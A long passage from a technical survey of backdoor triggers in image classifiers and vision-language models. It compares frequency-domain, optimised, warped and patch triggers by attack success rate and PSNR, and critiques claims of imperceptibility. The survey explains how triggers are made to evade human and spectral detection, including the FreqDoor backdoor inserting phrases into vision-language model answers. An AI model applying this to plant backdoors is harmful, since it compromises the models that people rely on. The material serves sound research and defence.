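A network has to pick out a change of one or two levels from pictures whose pixels vary by dozens. *Rethinking CNN's Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain* (Rao, Wang and Liu, 2024) attributes its ability to do this to differences in how closely frequencies are tied to the label. An image's low frequencies contain its broad shapes and large areas of colour, which usually make it clear whether it shows a truck or a bird, and networks tend to learn from these first. When a picture of a truck is labelled "bird", its low frequencies still look like those of thousands of correctly labelled trucks, so a trigger placed there has to compete with strong evidence for another class. High frequencies are only weakly tied to the label, so a small regular change there faces little competing evidence.

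Rao and colleagues tested fixed random noise, adding it to either the low-frequency or the high-frequency DCT coefficients. In the high band, an intensity of 0.06 was enough for a high attack success rate, whereas the low band needed 0.8 and still had a lower rate.

The ratio of these intensities is about 13, but it isn't a fair comparison of energy unless the two bands contain equally many coefficients. The energy of such noise is proportional to the number of coefficients n times the squared intensity ρ²:

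$$\frac{E_{\text{low}}}{E_{\text{high}}}=\frac{n_{\text{low}}}{n_{\text{high}}}\times\left(\frac{0.8}{0.06}\right)^2\approx\frac{n_{\text{low}}}{n_{\text{high}}}\times 178$$

In a related experiment, Rao and colleagues set the boundary a third of the way up the frequency scale. The low band then holds the coefficients below the boundary in both directions (one ninth of the total), and the high band holds those above it in both directions (four ninths). With the same boundary here, the low band would have needed about 44 times as much energy instead of 178. The advantage of high frequencies would disappear only if the low band held about 0.5% of all coefficients. The exact ratio is uncertain, but high frequencies probably do have an advantage.

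In another experiment, Rao and colleagues separated the part of a patch that people see from the part that makes the backdoor work. They took the change made by a BadNets patch, kept only the quarter of its DCT coefficients with the highest frequencies in both directions, and trained on images altered in this way. The ASR on CIFAR-10 was 99.82%, compared with 99.99% for the full patch. For a plain white square, that quarter holds less than 1% of the squared change, and removing the rest would raise the PSNR from 24 dB to about 46 dB or more.

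The reduced patch also worked on a vision transformer, where the attack success rate rose from 93.8% to 99.1%. On Tiny-ImageNet the rate rose from 97.2% to 99.2%, though benign accuracy fell from 65.3% to 61.2%. So a network can learn a patch from little more than traces of its edges. Rao and colleagues call the reduced patch invisible based on example pictures, again without testing it on viewers.

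A second possible explanation doesn't depend on labels. Under the 1/f² rule for natural images, the typical size of a coefficient falls as 1/f, so the same change to a coefficient is seven times as large, relative to ordinary variation, at seven times the frequency. Results for FTrojan partly fit this. Wang and colleagues changed single coefficients by the same amount at different frequencies on CIFAR-10. The ASR was 70.9% one eighth of the way up the frequency scale and 99.9% seven eighths of the way up. But it was only 13.7% a quarter of the way up, close to the rate with no backdoor. On traffic signs, the ASR was instead higher at one quarter (77.1%) than at one eighth (44.7%). Unless these are chance differences between training runs, frequency alone doesn't determine how easily a network learns a wave.

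Hammoud and Ghanem chose trigger frequencies by measuring how sensitive a network was to each one. They trained a clean network, added waves of equal size to its test images one frequency at a time, and recorded how many errors each wave caused. They then built triggers from the frequencies that caused the most errors. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 1% of the training images poisoned, the ASR was 87.7%. Randomly chosen frequencies gave 53.9% and 56.9% at a similar PSNR, and two triggers built from the least sensitive frequencies gave 22.6% and 0.3%. The attacker needs the network's architecture and its training data, which is more than FTrojan requires.

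Hammoud and Ghanem argue that the sensitive frequencies are the ones the network relies on for ordinary classification, which seems to contradict Rao and colleagues' argument that good trigger frequencies have little to do with the true label. Both sets of results could arise because a wave of fixed size is a bigger disturbance at frequencies where natural images vary little. A network would then be sensitive to those frequencies without using them much. Neither paper tests this directly. Scaling each wave to the natural variation at its frequency would help decide between the explanations.

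### Frequency-domain triggers in 2025 and 2026

Later designs mostly address two weaknesses of FTrojan. Compression removes much of a high-frequency trigger, and *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) points out that FTrojan's altered coefficients remain visible in the image's spectrum, which the detectors of Zeng and colleagues check for anomalies. Some researchers therefore use smoother triggers. Others, as in *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024), search for changes that are small in both the pixels and the spectrum.

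In *3S-Attack*, Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2025) take the trigger from a genuine image of the target class. They train a preliminary model, find the regions of the image that matter most to its prediction, and select the DCT coefficients that barely change when the other regions are suppressed. They then shift the coefficients of the poisoned images towards these values, limiting how much any pixel may change. They aim to make triggered images resemble ordinary members of the target class in the network's internal representations as well as in appearance.

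On CIFAR-10, this trigger had an ASR of 89.3% at a PSNR of 35.7 dB. In the same tests, WaNet had a higher ASR (93.4%) but a lower PSNR (30.0 dB). On animal photographs of 128 × 128 pixels, this trigger reached an ASR of 97.4% at 30.8 dB. Yin and colleagues did not include FTrojan in their comparison. FTrojan's published results on CIFAR-10 are better than this trigger's by both measures, although they come from a different network and training set-up. Image classifiers were already learning almost invisible triggers with near-perfect reliability by 2022, and progress since then has been mainly in statistical stealth.

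*FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) tested whether frequency-domain triggers work on three open vision-language models (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and LLaVA), which take a picture, often with a question, and answer in text. The attack uses the Fourier transform, which describes each wave in an image by its amplitude and its phase (where its peaks fall). The trigger mixes some of a second picture's amplitudes into the original and keeps the original's phases, which preserve most of the layout. When the backdoor works, the model inserts a chosen phrase into an otherwise sensible answer.

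| Model | Captions, Flickr8k | Captions, COCO | Questions, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 99.6% | 89.3% | 99.6% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.8% | 83.6% | 92.4% |
| LLaVA | 98.4% | 54.5% | 79.6% |

These success rates required much more poisoning and a larger change to the image than FTrojan did. Poisoned examples made up 40% of the training data. At the default setting, where 15% of the selected amplitudes came from the second picture, the PSNR was about 27.7 dB. A typical pixel value then changes by about 10 levels, which is closer to SIG than to FTrojan. The PSNR alone doesn't support Prodhan and colleagues' description of the trigger as visually imperceptible. When they reduced the second picture's share to 5% at test time, the PSNR rose to 33 dB and the ASR fell to between 20% and 32%. A visible patch did at least as well on BLIP-2, with an ASR of 99.9% on Flickr8k and 99.2% on COCO.

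The models also responded to different frequencies than the image classifiers did. When Prodhan and colleagues restricted the trigger to low frequencies, the ASR was between 50% and 56%, compared with at most 4% for only middle or high frequencies. Rao and colleagues' results appear to show the reverse, though the two tests differ in important ways.

Prodhan and colleagues took a model that had already learned the trigger and tested it on one band at a time, rather than training a new model for each band. Their test therefore shows which part of that trigger the model relied on. The bands also differed greatly in energy. Photographs have little amplitude at high frequencies, so mixing two of them changes little there. The PSNR was 29.2 dB for the low band and 47.7 dB for the high band, which means the squared change was about 70 times as large for the low-frequency trigger. Rao and colleagues,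 by contrast, had set the intensity in each band directly.

The training method may also have mattered. Prodhan and colleagues kept the image encoder fixed and trained only the projector, a small component that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. If the encoder discards faint high-frequency detail, training the projector cannot recover it, whereas an image classifier trained from scratch can learn filters for it. Training the encoder too, with equal energy in each band, would show whether vision-language models differ from classifiers or whether this trigger had too little high-frequency content to learn.

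## Triggers found by optimisation or made by warping

FTrojan uses waves chosen by hand, based on research on human vision. An optimised trigger instead comes from an algorithm, which searches for a small change that pushes a network strongly towards the target label.

### The objective and the norms

In its simplest form, the search looks for the change δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_i \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta),\,t\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

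Here ℓ is the same penalty as in training, so a low sum means the network gives the target label t a high probability. The norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change, and ε is the limit on it. Some researchers add the norm to the sum as a penalty instead of setting a fixed limit.

The network f in this formula should be the backdoored network, but that network doesn't exist until someone has trained it on images with the trigger. Gao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger*, write the problem as one optimisation inside another, where the outer one adjusts the trigger and the inner one trains the network. Solving it exactly would mean training a new network for every candidate trigger. Researchers therefore either search for a trigger using a clean, already trained network, called a surrogate, or alternate between updating the trigger and updating the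 classifier.

The choice of norm largely determines what the trigger looks like.

| Norm | What it measures | Typical look under a tight limit |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | How many values or pixels change | A few specks or a small patch, possibly very bright |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | Faint, uneven texture |
| L∞ | Largest change to any one value | Fine, even grain over the whole picture |

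For example, suppose an image has four values, and raising each by one step increases the target label's score by 4, 2, 1 and 1 points. With an L∞ limit of 1, it is best to raise all four by one step, for 8 points. With an L0 limit of 1, only the first value should change, and raising it by two steps also gives 8 points. With an L2 limit of 2, the best changes are proportional to the effects (about 1.7, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 steps) and give 9.4 points. All three changes have the same squared error and therefore the same PSNR, although they would look quite different.

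### Hidden text and norm-limited noise

Steganography, or hiding messages in ordinary-looking files, provided one of the first nearly invisible triggers. A computer stores each colour value as eight bits, and changing the last bit moves the value by a single level. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2019) hid a 500-character text in these last bits. The text takes up 4,000 bits but a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so the rest goes into the second-to-last bits. About half the bits already match the text and don't need to change, so the mean squared error is roughly 1.1 and the PSNR is about 48 dB.

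Each of these backdoors applied to images of one original class, such as stop signs. On three pairs of traffic-sign classes, the ASR was between 92.6% and 98.9%. When Li, Xue and colleagues changed the same labels without hiding any text, the ASR was at most 2.1%, so the network had learned the hidden text. Results varied more on handwritten digits, where the lowest ASR among the 90 pairs was 68%. The length of the text also affected training time. On CIFAR-10, the network took 300 passes through the training data to learn a text of 200 characters, but only 11 to learn one of 600.

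Their second method starts from random noise and adjusts it until it strongly activates one unit near the end of the network, chosen for its close link to the target label. During this process, a penalty on the L0, L2 or L∞ norm shrinks the noise. With the L2 penalty, the ASR was above 90% on CIFAR-10 at every trigger size they tested, but on traffic signs it passed 80% only with the largest triggers. Networks learned the L0 triggers, which changed just a few pixels, in fewer training passes than the L2 triggers.

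Keeping the L∞ norm small did not always keep the image close to the original. On traffic signs, the L∞ trigger scored 0.890 on a variant of SSIM, about the same as a visible trigger from earlier work (0.892), while an L2 trigger scored 0.991. The L∞ norm limits only the largest change in pixel values, so thousands of smaller changes can add up. Both methods retrain an existing model on poisoned images, so the attacker must control the retraining as well as the data.

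### A separate trigger for every image

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack, usually called ISSBA, that varies the trigger from image to image instead of repeating a fixed pattern. An encoder network hides a short string in each image by adding noise that depends on the image. A second network learns to read the string back, and the two are trained together with penalties for visible changes. A classifier later trained on the poisoned images learns to associate the hidden string with the target label.

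ISSBA needs access only to the training data. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the ASR was 99.5% on 200 ImageNet classes and 100% on photographs of 100 celebrities. With 2% poisoned, the ASR was still above 95%. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) uses a similar encoder to attack models inside phone apps.

The change is larger than one would expect from the name "invisible". On ImageNet the PSNR was 27.2 dB, so a typical pixel value moved by about 11 levels, and the largest change was 83 levels. A white square at low opacity changed the images much less by both measures, with a PSNR of 45.8 dB and a largest change of 23 levels. Li, Li and colleagues nevertheless judged from example images that the square was quite obvious, especially on dark backgrounds, while their own images looked natural. This is their own visual judgement, but it fits the earlier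 finding that PSNR is a poor way to compare a patch with a change spread over the picture.

They also tested whether noise made for one image would work on another. On ImageNet, swapping the noise cut the ASR from 99.5% to 23.3%. On faces, the ASR was still 98.1%, perhaps because aligned faces are so alike that the encoder gives them all similar noise, making the trigger less specific to each image.

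### Moving pixels instead of adding a pattern

WaNet doesn't search for a trigger at all. Nguyen and Tran generate one random warp and apply it to every poisoned image. They place a coarse grid over the picture, shift each grid point slightly in a random direction and interpolate between the points to get a smooth field of displacements M. The value at position p then comes from a nearby position:

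$$T(x)(p)=x\big(p+M(p)\big)$$

A small displacement changes a pixel's brightness by roughly the slope of the brightness at that point multiplied by the distance moved. In a clear sky the slope is almost zero, so hardly anything changes. At an edge where brightness rises by 40 levels per pixel, a shift of a quarter of a pixel changes the value by 10 levels. A warp therefore makes its largest changes where the picture already has edges and texture to mask them, which a fixed added pattern cannot do.

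Nguyen and Tran found that a network trained on warped images with ordinary poisoning responded to small artefacts in individual pixels instead of the warp. They fixed this by adding images with other random warps and correct labels, which taught the network to react only to the chosen warp. The attacker must control the training to do this, at least in the form they describe.

With 10% of the images carrying the warp, the ASR was between 98.8% and 99.9% on four datasets. On CIFAR-10, eight different random warps gave an average ASR of 99.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The results of Tajalli and colleagues, who used half that poisoning rate, varied far more. Nguyen and Tran also displayed 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, and 96% still received the chosen label.

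### Training the trigger and the classifier together

In *LIRA*, Doan, Lao and colleagues train a classifier alongside a trigger generator, which produces a faint change for each image. The classifier learns to label clean images correctly and changed images as the target class, while the generator adapts its changes to what the classifier currently responds to. After several rounds, they freeze the generator and continue training only the classifier. The attacker must control the whole training process.

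Doan and colleagues limited the change to any pixel value to 0.005 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 1.3 levels out of 255, which guarantees a PSNR of at least 46 dB. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so no value in a saved image would differ from the original by more than one level. The ASR was 100%, to the nearest percentage point, on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet.

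They also report little difference in performance for limits from 0.001 to 0.1. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a level, so saving the image would round it away. The result at that limit can only hold if the network receives the unrounded numbers, which an attacker who supplies ordinary image files cannot arrange.

The later paper *PASTA* reports a PSNR of only 30 to 31 dB for LIRA on vision transformers, with an ASR of 100%. A limit of 0.005 cannot produce a PSNR that low, so the settings must have differed. The visibility of a LIRA trigger depends on the limit the attacker chooses, so it can't be inferred from the method's name alone.

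### Few pixels and small changes

A patch has a low L0 norm but a high L∞ norm, while a faint change over the whole image has the reverse. Gao and colleagues' sparse and invisible trigger limits both norms, changing at most 100 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, each by at most 8 levels. If every colour value in those pixels changed by the full 8 levels, the PSNR would be about 40 dB, close to FTrojan's.

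The trigger was found using a surrogate model, and 1% of the training images were then poisoned. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 for one type of network.

| Trigger | Pixels changed | Largest change (0–1 scale) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 9 | 0.81 | 100% |
| Blend | 1,020 | 0.19 | 98.2% |
| WaNet | 1,016 | 0.19 | 47.9% |
| ISSBA | 1,024 | 0.05 | 0.8% |
| Optimised noise over the whole image | 1,020 | 0.03 | 85.5% |
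| Random noise in 100 pixels | 100 | 0.03 | 2.9% |
| Optimised noise in 100 random pixels | 100 | 0.03 | 88.5% |
| Sparse and invisible trigger | 100 | 0.03 | 97.6% |

WaNet and ISSBA do badly here mainly, it seems, because the original experiments had used ten times as many poisoned images.

The triggers in the last three rows all obey the same limits, so their results show where the sparse trigger's strength comes from. Optimising the values raises the ASR from 2.9% to 88.5%, and choosing the positions as well adds another nine points. The positions matter much more on larger photographs of faces, where the ASR was 1.7% for random noise, 27.8% with optimised values in random positions, and 96.2% when the algorithm chose both.

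The algorithm tended to choose pixels where an object of the target class would usually be. For "airplane", for instance, the chosen pixels lay roughly along the fuselage and wings. The trigger therefore seems to rely on features the network already associates with the target label, which may be why so few faint pixels are enough.

### Asking people to find the altered images

In their traffic-sign test, Nguyen and Tran mixed 25 pictures with an altered copy of each. They first explained to the 40 participants how the trigger worked and what traces it left. Each person then judged whether each picture was genuine, which gave 2,000 answers for every type of trigger. Doan and colleagues used the same design to test LIRA, and Wang, Zhai and Ma used it in *BppAttack* to test their trigger, which coarsens an image's colours.

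| Trigger and test | Altered images judged genuine | Genuine images judged altered | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (Nguyen and Tran) | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| WaNet (Nguyen and Tran) | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| WaNet (Wang, Zhai and Ma) | 42.0% | 21.8% | 30.9% |
| LIRA (Doan and colleagues) | 60.8% | 40.0% | 50.4% |
| BppAttack (Wang, Zhai and Ma) | 50.7% | 48.1% | 49.4% |

The first column can mislead unless it is compared with how often participants called genuine images altered. With LIRA, they called 39.2% of the altered images altered and 40.0% of the genuine ones, so they could not tell the two apart. LIRA's 60.8% looks better than guessing only because participants preferred the answer "genuine". With WaNet, they identified 61.4% of the altered images and wrongly flagged only 17.4% of the genuine ones. The warp was much harder to spot than a patch, but people who knew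 what to look for could still find it more often than not.

Doan and colleagues report figures for older triggers that exactly match Nguyen and Tran's. They probably reused the earlier results, in which case their comparison of LIRA with WaNet uses results from two separate tests. Wang, Zhai and Ma report slightly different figures for WaNet, which suggests that they ran their own test and makes the original result more credible.

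Gao and colleagues instead showed 20 people five sets of images, each with four clean images and one altered one, and asked them to pick the altered one. Because everyone had to choose exactly one image per set, a preference for answering "genuine" could not affect the result. Participants were right 23% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. With only 100 answers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 31%, so the test rules out easy detection but not a slight ability to see the trigger.

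Telling people about the trigger makes these tests stricter than a casual look through a dataset, but the tests are narrow in other ways. Traffic signs have circles and straight edges, and Nguyen and Tran found that an imperfect circle or a slightly curved edge could reveal the warp. The same warp might be harder to see in a picture of a frog. Participants also judged pictures without their labels, so the tests don't account for the possibility that a wrong label would reveal the attack.

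### What optimisation gains and costs

Optimisation changes the image where the network is sensitive, and a limit on the size of the change keeps it small enough for people to overlook. To estimate the gain roughly, suppose all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image affect the target label's score equally. If each value moves a little in the direction that raises the score, all 3,072 effects add up. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically equal to about √3,072 ≈ 55 individual effects. On a clean network, the optimised pattern therefore has about 55 times the effect of random noise of the same size.

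The advantage of optimisation is smaller for a backdoor, because poisoned training can make a network respond to a pattern that previously had no effect on its output. FTrojan shows that a fixed wave can work almost perfectly without a search. Optimisation seems most useful when the attacker can change only a few pixels or poison only a few images.

These methods require very different levels of access. Gao and colleagues found a good sparse trigger with a tenth of the training data, even though a surrogate model trained on that tenth was only 70.7% accurate. The final ASR was 97.1%, almost the same as with all the data, but it fell to 65.4% with a twentieth of the data. LIRA requires full control of the data and the training process. A dataset owner who wants a watermark could therefore use the sparse trigger but usually not LIRA.

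The computation ISSBA needs is a smaller drawback. Training its encoder for ImageNet took 7 hours and 35 minutes, and adding the trigger then took 0.2 seconds per image. An attacker can also reuse an encoder on a different dataset. One trained on faces gave an ASR of 99.4% on ImageNet.

Wang, Zhai and Ma object that learned triggers depend on a particular model and take a long time to make. The first objection fits LIRA best, because its generator and classifier adapt to each other, and fits ISSBA less well, because its encoder trains without the classifier. Gao and colleagues tested this dependence by searching for a trigger with one of four networks and attacking another. The trigger worked well in every case, with some variation. All four networks came from two convolutional families, so the test doesn't show that the trigger would transfer to a very different design.

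Their other objection is that norms and SSIM don't match human vision, so an algorithm that optimises them may not produce the least visible trigger. Instead of searching for a trigger, they reduce each colour channel from 256 shades to 32, which moves a value by at most about 4 levels, and then spread the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels to avoid visible bands. The ASR on CIFAR-10 was 99.9%. But the change was so small that ordinary training had trouble learning it, so they had to design a special training method, which means the attacker must still control the training.

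### Optimised triggers and vision transformers

Most of these triggers were designed for convolutional networks, and some work poorly on vision transformers. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) examined publicly available backdoored transformers. At a poisoning rate of 1%, some of these models had an ASR of only 40% to 70%. The researchers excluded one low-frequency trigger because its ASR was always below 5%.

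To study how the transformers represent a trigger, they also subtracted each model's internal activations for clean images from those for the triggered versions and averaged the differences, which gave a single direction. Removing this direction from the weights reduced the average ASR over 33 models from 97.7% to 6.7%, while benign accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. So even a trigger that differs from image to image, such as ISSBA's or WaNet's, mostly becomes one common signal inside the network. On all three datasets, the signal from ISSBA's trigger reached the part of the network that collects information for the final prediction at around the fifth or sixth of twelve layers.

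*PASTA* uses the way transformers share information between the squares of an image. In a small convolutional network, a patch trigger stopped working when it was moved by a few pixels, but in a transformer, a trigger learned in one square often worked in others. This effect weakened as the trigger became fainter. When the researchers reduced the trigger's L2 norm from 4 to 0.5, the average ASR over all 196 squares fell from 98.9% to 67.0%.

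To make a faint trigger work anywhere in the image, they placed it in different squares during training and alternated between optimising the trigger and optimising the model. This again requires full control of the training. The ASR was between 98.7% and 99.99% on four datasets, with at most 2% of the images poisoned, and the PSNR was between 54 and 65 dB. The PSNR is this high partly because only one square in 196 changes. Within that square, a typical pixel value changes by roughly 2 to 7 levels, about as much as with a good full-image trigger.

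## How resolution changes the visibility of a patch

Any patch, including *PASTA*'s trigger, has a higher PSNR when it takes up less of the image, because PSNR depends on the error averaged over all pixels. Enlarging the image around a patch therefore raises the PSNR, even though the patch stays as bright and as sharp as before.

### A fixed patch on a growing image

Suppose a patch k pixels wide sits on a square image n pixels wide, and changes the values under it by c on the 0-to-1 scale. It covers (k/n)² of the image, and nothing else changes, so

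$$\text{MSE}=\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^2c^2,\qquad \text{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{n}{k}-20\log_{10}c$$

If the image grows from width n₁ to width n₂ and the patch stays the same, the PSNR rises by

$$20\log_{10}\frac{n_2}{n_1}$$

Doubling the width adds 6 dB. This formula doesn't depend on the patch's size or contrast, so the gain is the same for a glaring patch as for a faint one.

The 4 × 4 patch from the earlier calculation covers 1.56% of an image 32 pixels wide and has a PSNR of about 24 dB if it changes its pixels by half the brightness range. Many networks take images 224 pixels wide, where the same patch covers 16 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.03%. The sevenfold increase in width adds 16.9 dB, bringing the PSNR to about 41 dB.

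Measurements by Tajalli and colleagues agree with the rule. DFBA, one of the ten attacks they measured, edits the weights of a trained model and uses a patch of fixed size. Its PSNR is 6.0 dB higher on Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, whose images are half as wide. Its PSNR on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, is consistent with images about 80 pixels wide.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
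|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size patch (DFBA) | 25.3 dB | 31.3 dB | 33.1 dB |
| Patch (BadNets) | 25.8 dB | 26.5 dB | 26.0 dB |
| Blend | 21.0 dB | 20.9 dB | 20.0 dB |
| Coarser colours (BppAttack) | 40.5 dB | 40.6 dB | 40.6 dB |

The BadNets patch is barely less visible at higher resolution because it grows with the image. Its total change to the pixel values is more than four times as large on Tiny-ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. The blend and BppAttack triggers alter the whole image, so a larger image doesn't dilute them.

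### What PSNR misses

FTrojan's faint wave also had a PSNR of 41 dB on CIFAR-10, although it changes a typical pixel value by only about 2 levels, while the square changes its 16 pixels by about 128.

At 224 pixels, the square has a higher PSNR than even FTrojan. Wang and colleagues repeat their wave in every 32 × 32 block, so its PSNR does not rise with image width, and for larger images they increased the change to each coefficient from 30 to 50. The resulting PSNR on ImageNet was 37.7 dB, so FTrojan's squared error was about twice that of the square. Researchers still use PSNR to judge visibility. *IU* (2026), for example, describes triggers with a PSNR of 26 to 34 dB as visually imperceptible, and the plain square's PSNR is at least 7 dB higher than any of theirs.

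Yet people can see the square, at least on a plain background. On the monitor described earlier, with pixels a quarter of a millimetre wide, it is one millimetre across. From 60 cm away it spans about a tenth of a degree, several times the size of the finest detail a person with normal sight can make out.

The problem with PSNR is that it rises with the amount of untouched picture around the patch. If we crop the large picture to a 32-pixel square that contains the patch, the PSNR falls by 17 dB, from 41 to 24, although none of the remaining pixels has changed.

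SSIM has a similar weakness. It averages over small windows, usually 11 pixels wide, and only about 200 of the roughly 46,000 windows in a 224-pixel image overlap a 4-pixel patch. Even if SSIM fell to zero in all of them, the average would still be about 0.996. FTrojan's SSIM was 0.727 on 224-pixel ImageNet images, compared with 0.995 on CIFAR-10. A small window in a large photograph often contains little detail, which may be why even a faint pattern lowers the score so much.

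Other measures in Tajalli and colleagues' tests did not improve with resolution. For DFBA's patch, the largest change to any pixel value was 0.84 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on Tiny-ImageNet. Its LPIPS distance rose from 0.0017 to 0.0021, even though its PSNR improved by 6 dB. LPIPS also depends on the pictures, since the distance was 0.0077 on CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size as CIFAR-10's. Tajalli and colleagues recommend reporting the resolution alongside any such score. For a patch, the width in pixels and the largest change to a pixel value would be more informative than PSNR.

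### Same size in pixels, in proportion or on the screen

Two patches can be "the same size" because they have the same width in pixels, take up the same share of the image's width, or look equally large to a viewer. The table compares a patch that is always 4 pixels wide with one that is always an eighth of the image's width. Both patches change their pixels by half the range of pixel values, and the display scales every image to a width of 10 cm.

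| Image width | PSNR, 4-pixel patch | PSNR, one-eighth patch | 4-pixel patch on screen | One-eighth patch on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 24 dB | 24 dB | 12.5 mm | 12.5 mm |
| 64 pixels | 30 dB | 24 dB | 6.3 mm | 12.5 mm |
| 128 pixels | 36 dB | 24 dB | 3.1 mm | 12.5 mm |
| 224 pixels | 41 dB | 24 dB | 1.8 mm | 12.5 mm |

When all images are displayed at the same size, the 4-pixel patch looks smaller at higher resolution. PSNR also rises, which at least matches the direction of the change in visibility.

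If the display instead gives each image pixel one screen pixel, the 4-pixel patch is one millimetre wide on every picture, but the PSNR still rises by 17 dB from the smallest image to the largest. The patch takes longer to find in the largest picture, because a viewer has 49 times the area to search and usually more detail to look through, but it is just as visible once someone looks at the right spot.

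Researchers choose patch sizes in different ways, which makes results hard to compare across datasets. *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (2021) sets the patch at 5% to 20% of the image's shorter side, and notes that larger patches generally work better but are more obvious. *Sleeper Agent* (2021) uses 8 × 8 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 30 × 30 on ImageNet. The ImageNet patch has more pixels but covers only 1.79% of the image, compared with 6.25% on CIFAR-10, so at equal contrast the patched image's PSNR would be about 5 dB higher.

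### How large a patch has to be for a network to learn it

Networks can detect a patch 4 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) tested patches of different sizes on CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. They put a checkerboard patch on 75 of three million training images, gave those images captions describing the target class, and trained eight models for each patch size. To save computing time, they measured how much more alike the model's internal representations of two images became when both carried the patch. Patches of 2 × 2 pixels did not work, but 4 × 4 patches did, and 16 × 16 patches worked significantly better. Increasing the size further made little difference.

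Widening a patch from 4 to 16 pixels lowers its PSNR by 12 dB, according to the formula above. Even the 16-pixel patch covers only 0.5% of the picture.

In other experiments, patches had to be much larger. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) tested square patches 4%, 6% and 8% as wide as the image. They first enlarged the images, from 28 to 64 pixels wide for the handwritten digits of MNIST, from 32 to 128 for CIFAR-10 and from 64 to 224 for Tiny-ImageNet. An 8% patch is therefore about 10 pixels wide on CIFAR-10 and 18 on Tiny-ImageNet.

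Small differences in patch size sometimes had large effects. Enlarging a black patch from 6% to 8% of the width raised a ResNet's ASR from 40% to over 90% when the patch was in the bottom right corner of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. That increase in size lowers the PSNR by only 2.5 dB. In another setting, a GoogLeNet's ASR rose from around 10% to more than 80%. Abad and colleagues found that patch size mattered more than the poisoning rate across all their experiments. Koffas (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks*, also found that larger triggers succeeded more often in almost all cases, while the effect of position depended on the network.

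On Tiny-ImageNet, patches in the corners mostly failed. The ASR was usually around 0%, and the best case, a green patch at 8% of the width, reached about 40%. Patches in the middle worked. Abad and colleagues suggest this is because the objects in Tiny-ImageNet are not centred. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, since Tiny-ImageNet also has 200 classes instead of ten.

The training method probably explains much of the difference from CLIP. Abad and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet and trained only the last layer and some layers that rescale the signals. In AlexNet, an older network, the ASR was almost zero until they trained more layers. A network with fixed filters cannot learn a new one for a small patch, so it has to rely on the responses the patch produces in the existing filters, and a larger patch produces more of them. Abad and colleagues conclude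 that backdoors are easier to plant when a network trains from scratch. Carlini and Terzis trained the whole model, and their 4-pixel patch took up 1.8% of the image's width, less than half the smallest share in the other study. A minimum of 6% or 8% is therefore unlikely to be a general rule for large images.

*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) used two datasets of different resolution: photographs of flowers 224 pixels wide, and CIFAR-10. The triggers included a black square and a faint sine wave across the whole picture. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for three networks.

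| Network | Square, flowers | Square, CIFAR-10 | Sine wave, flowers | Sine wave, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75% | 74% | 24% | 90% |
| NasNet | 65% | 74% | 18% | 63% |
| NasNet-Mobile | 33% | 67% | 14% | 79% |

The datasets differ in more than resolution, so these results don't establish that waves work better on small images. The flower dataset has five classes of about 850 images each, while CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 5,000 training images each. Because Truong and colleagues poisoned the same share of the target class in both, CIFAR-10 had roughly six times as many poisoned images.

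The triggers may have differed as well. The square was 22 pixels wide and began 22 pixels from the top and left edges, so it could not fit on a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image unless the square was made smaller or the image larger. The wave had one cycle every 40 pixels, which gives 5.6 cycles across a flower photograph but less than one across a 32-pixel image. Unless the CIFAR-10 images were enlarged, the wave appeared as stripes on the flowers but as a gradual change in brightness on CIFAR-10. Measuring the effect of resolution alone would require the same photographs at several sizes, with the same number of poisoned images.

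### What resizing does to a trigger

Networks usually take images of one fixed size, so the training software resizes every picture first. In many experiments, researchers add the trigger after resizing, so the network receives it exactly as designed. A dataset owner who publishes marked image files has to add the trigger beforehand, without knowing how others will resize the files.

Shrinking an image can nearly erase a patch by averaging it with the pixels around it. When software reduces an image from 224 to 32 pixels wide by simple averaging, each new pixel is the mean of a 7 × 7 block. A 4 × 4 patch that falls inside one block fills 16 of its 49 pixels, so a change of 128 levels shrinks to about 42 levels in a single pixel. If the patch straddles four blocks equally, four pixels each change by only about 10 levels. If a photograph 4,000 pixels wide is reduced to 224, even a 4 × 4 patch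 inside one block would shift one pixel by only about 6 levels.

A patch that takes up a fixed share of the width survives much better. A 28-pixel patch on the 224-pixel image becomes a 4-pixel patch and keeps its contrast, though its edges blur somewhat if it does not line up with the blocks. It also reaches the network at the same size whatever the size of the original photograph. However, it is larger and easier to see in the published file.

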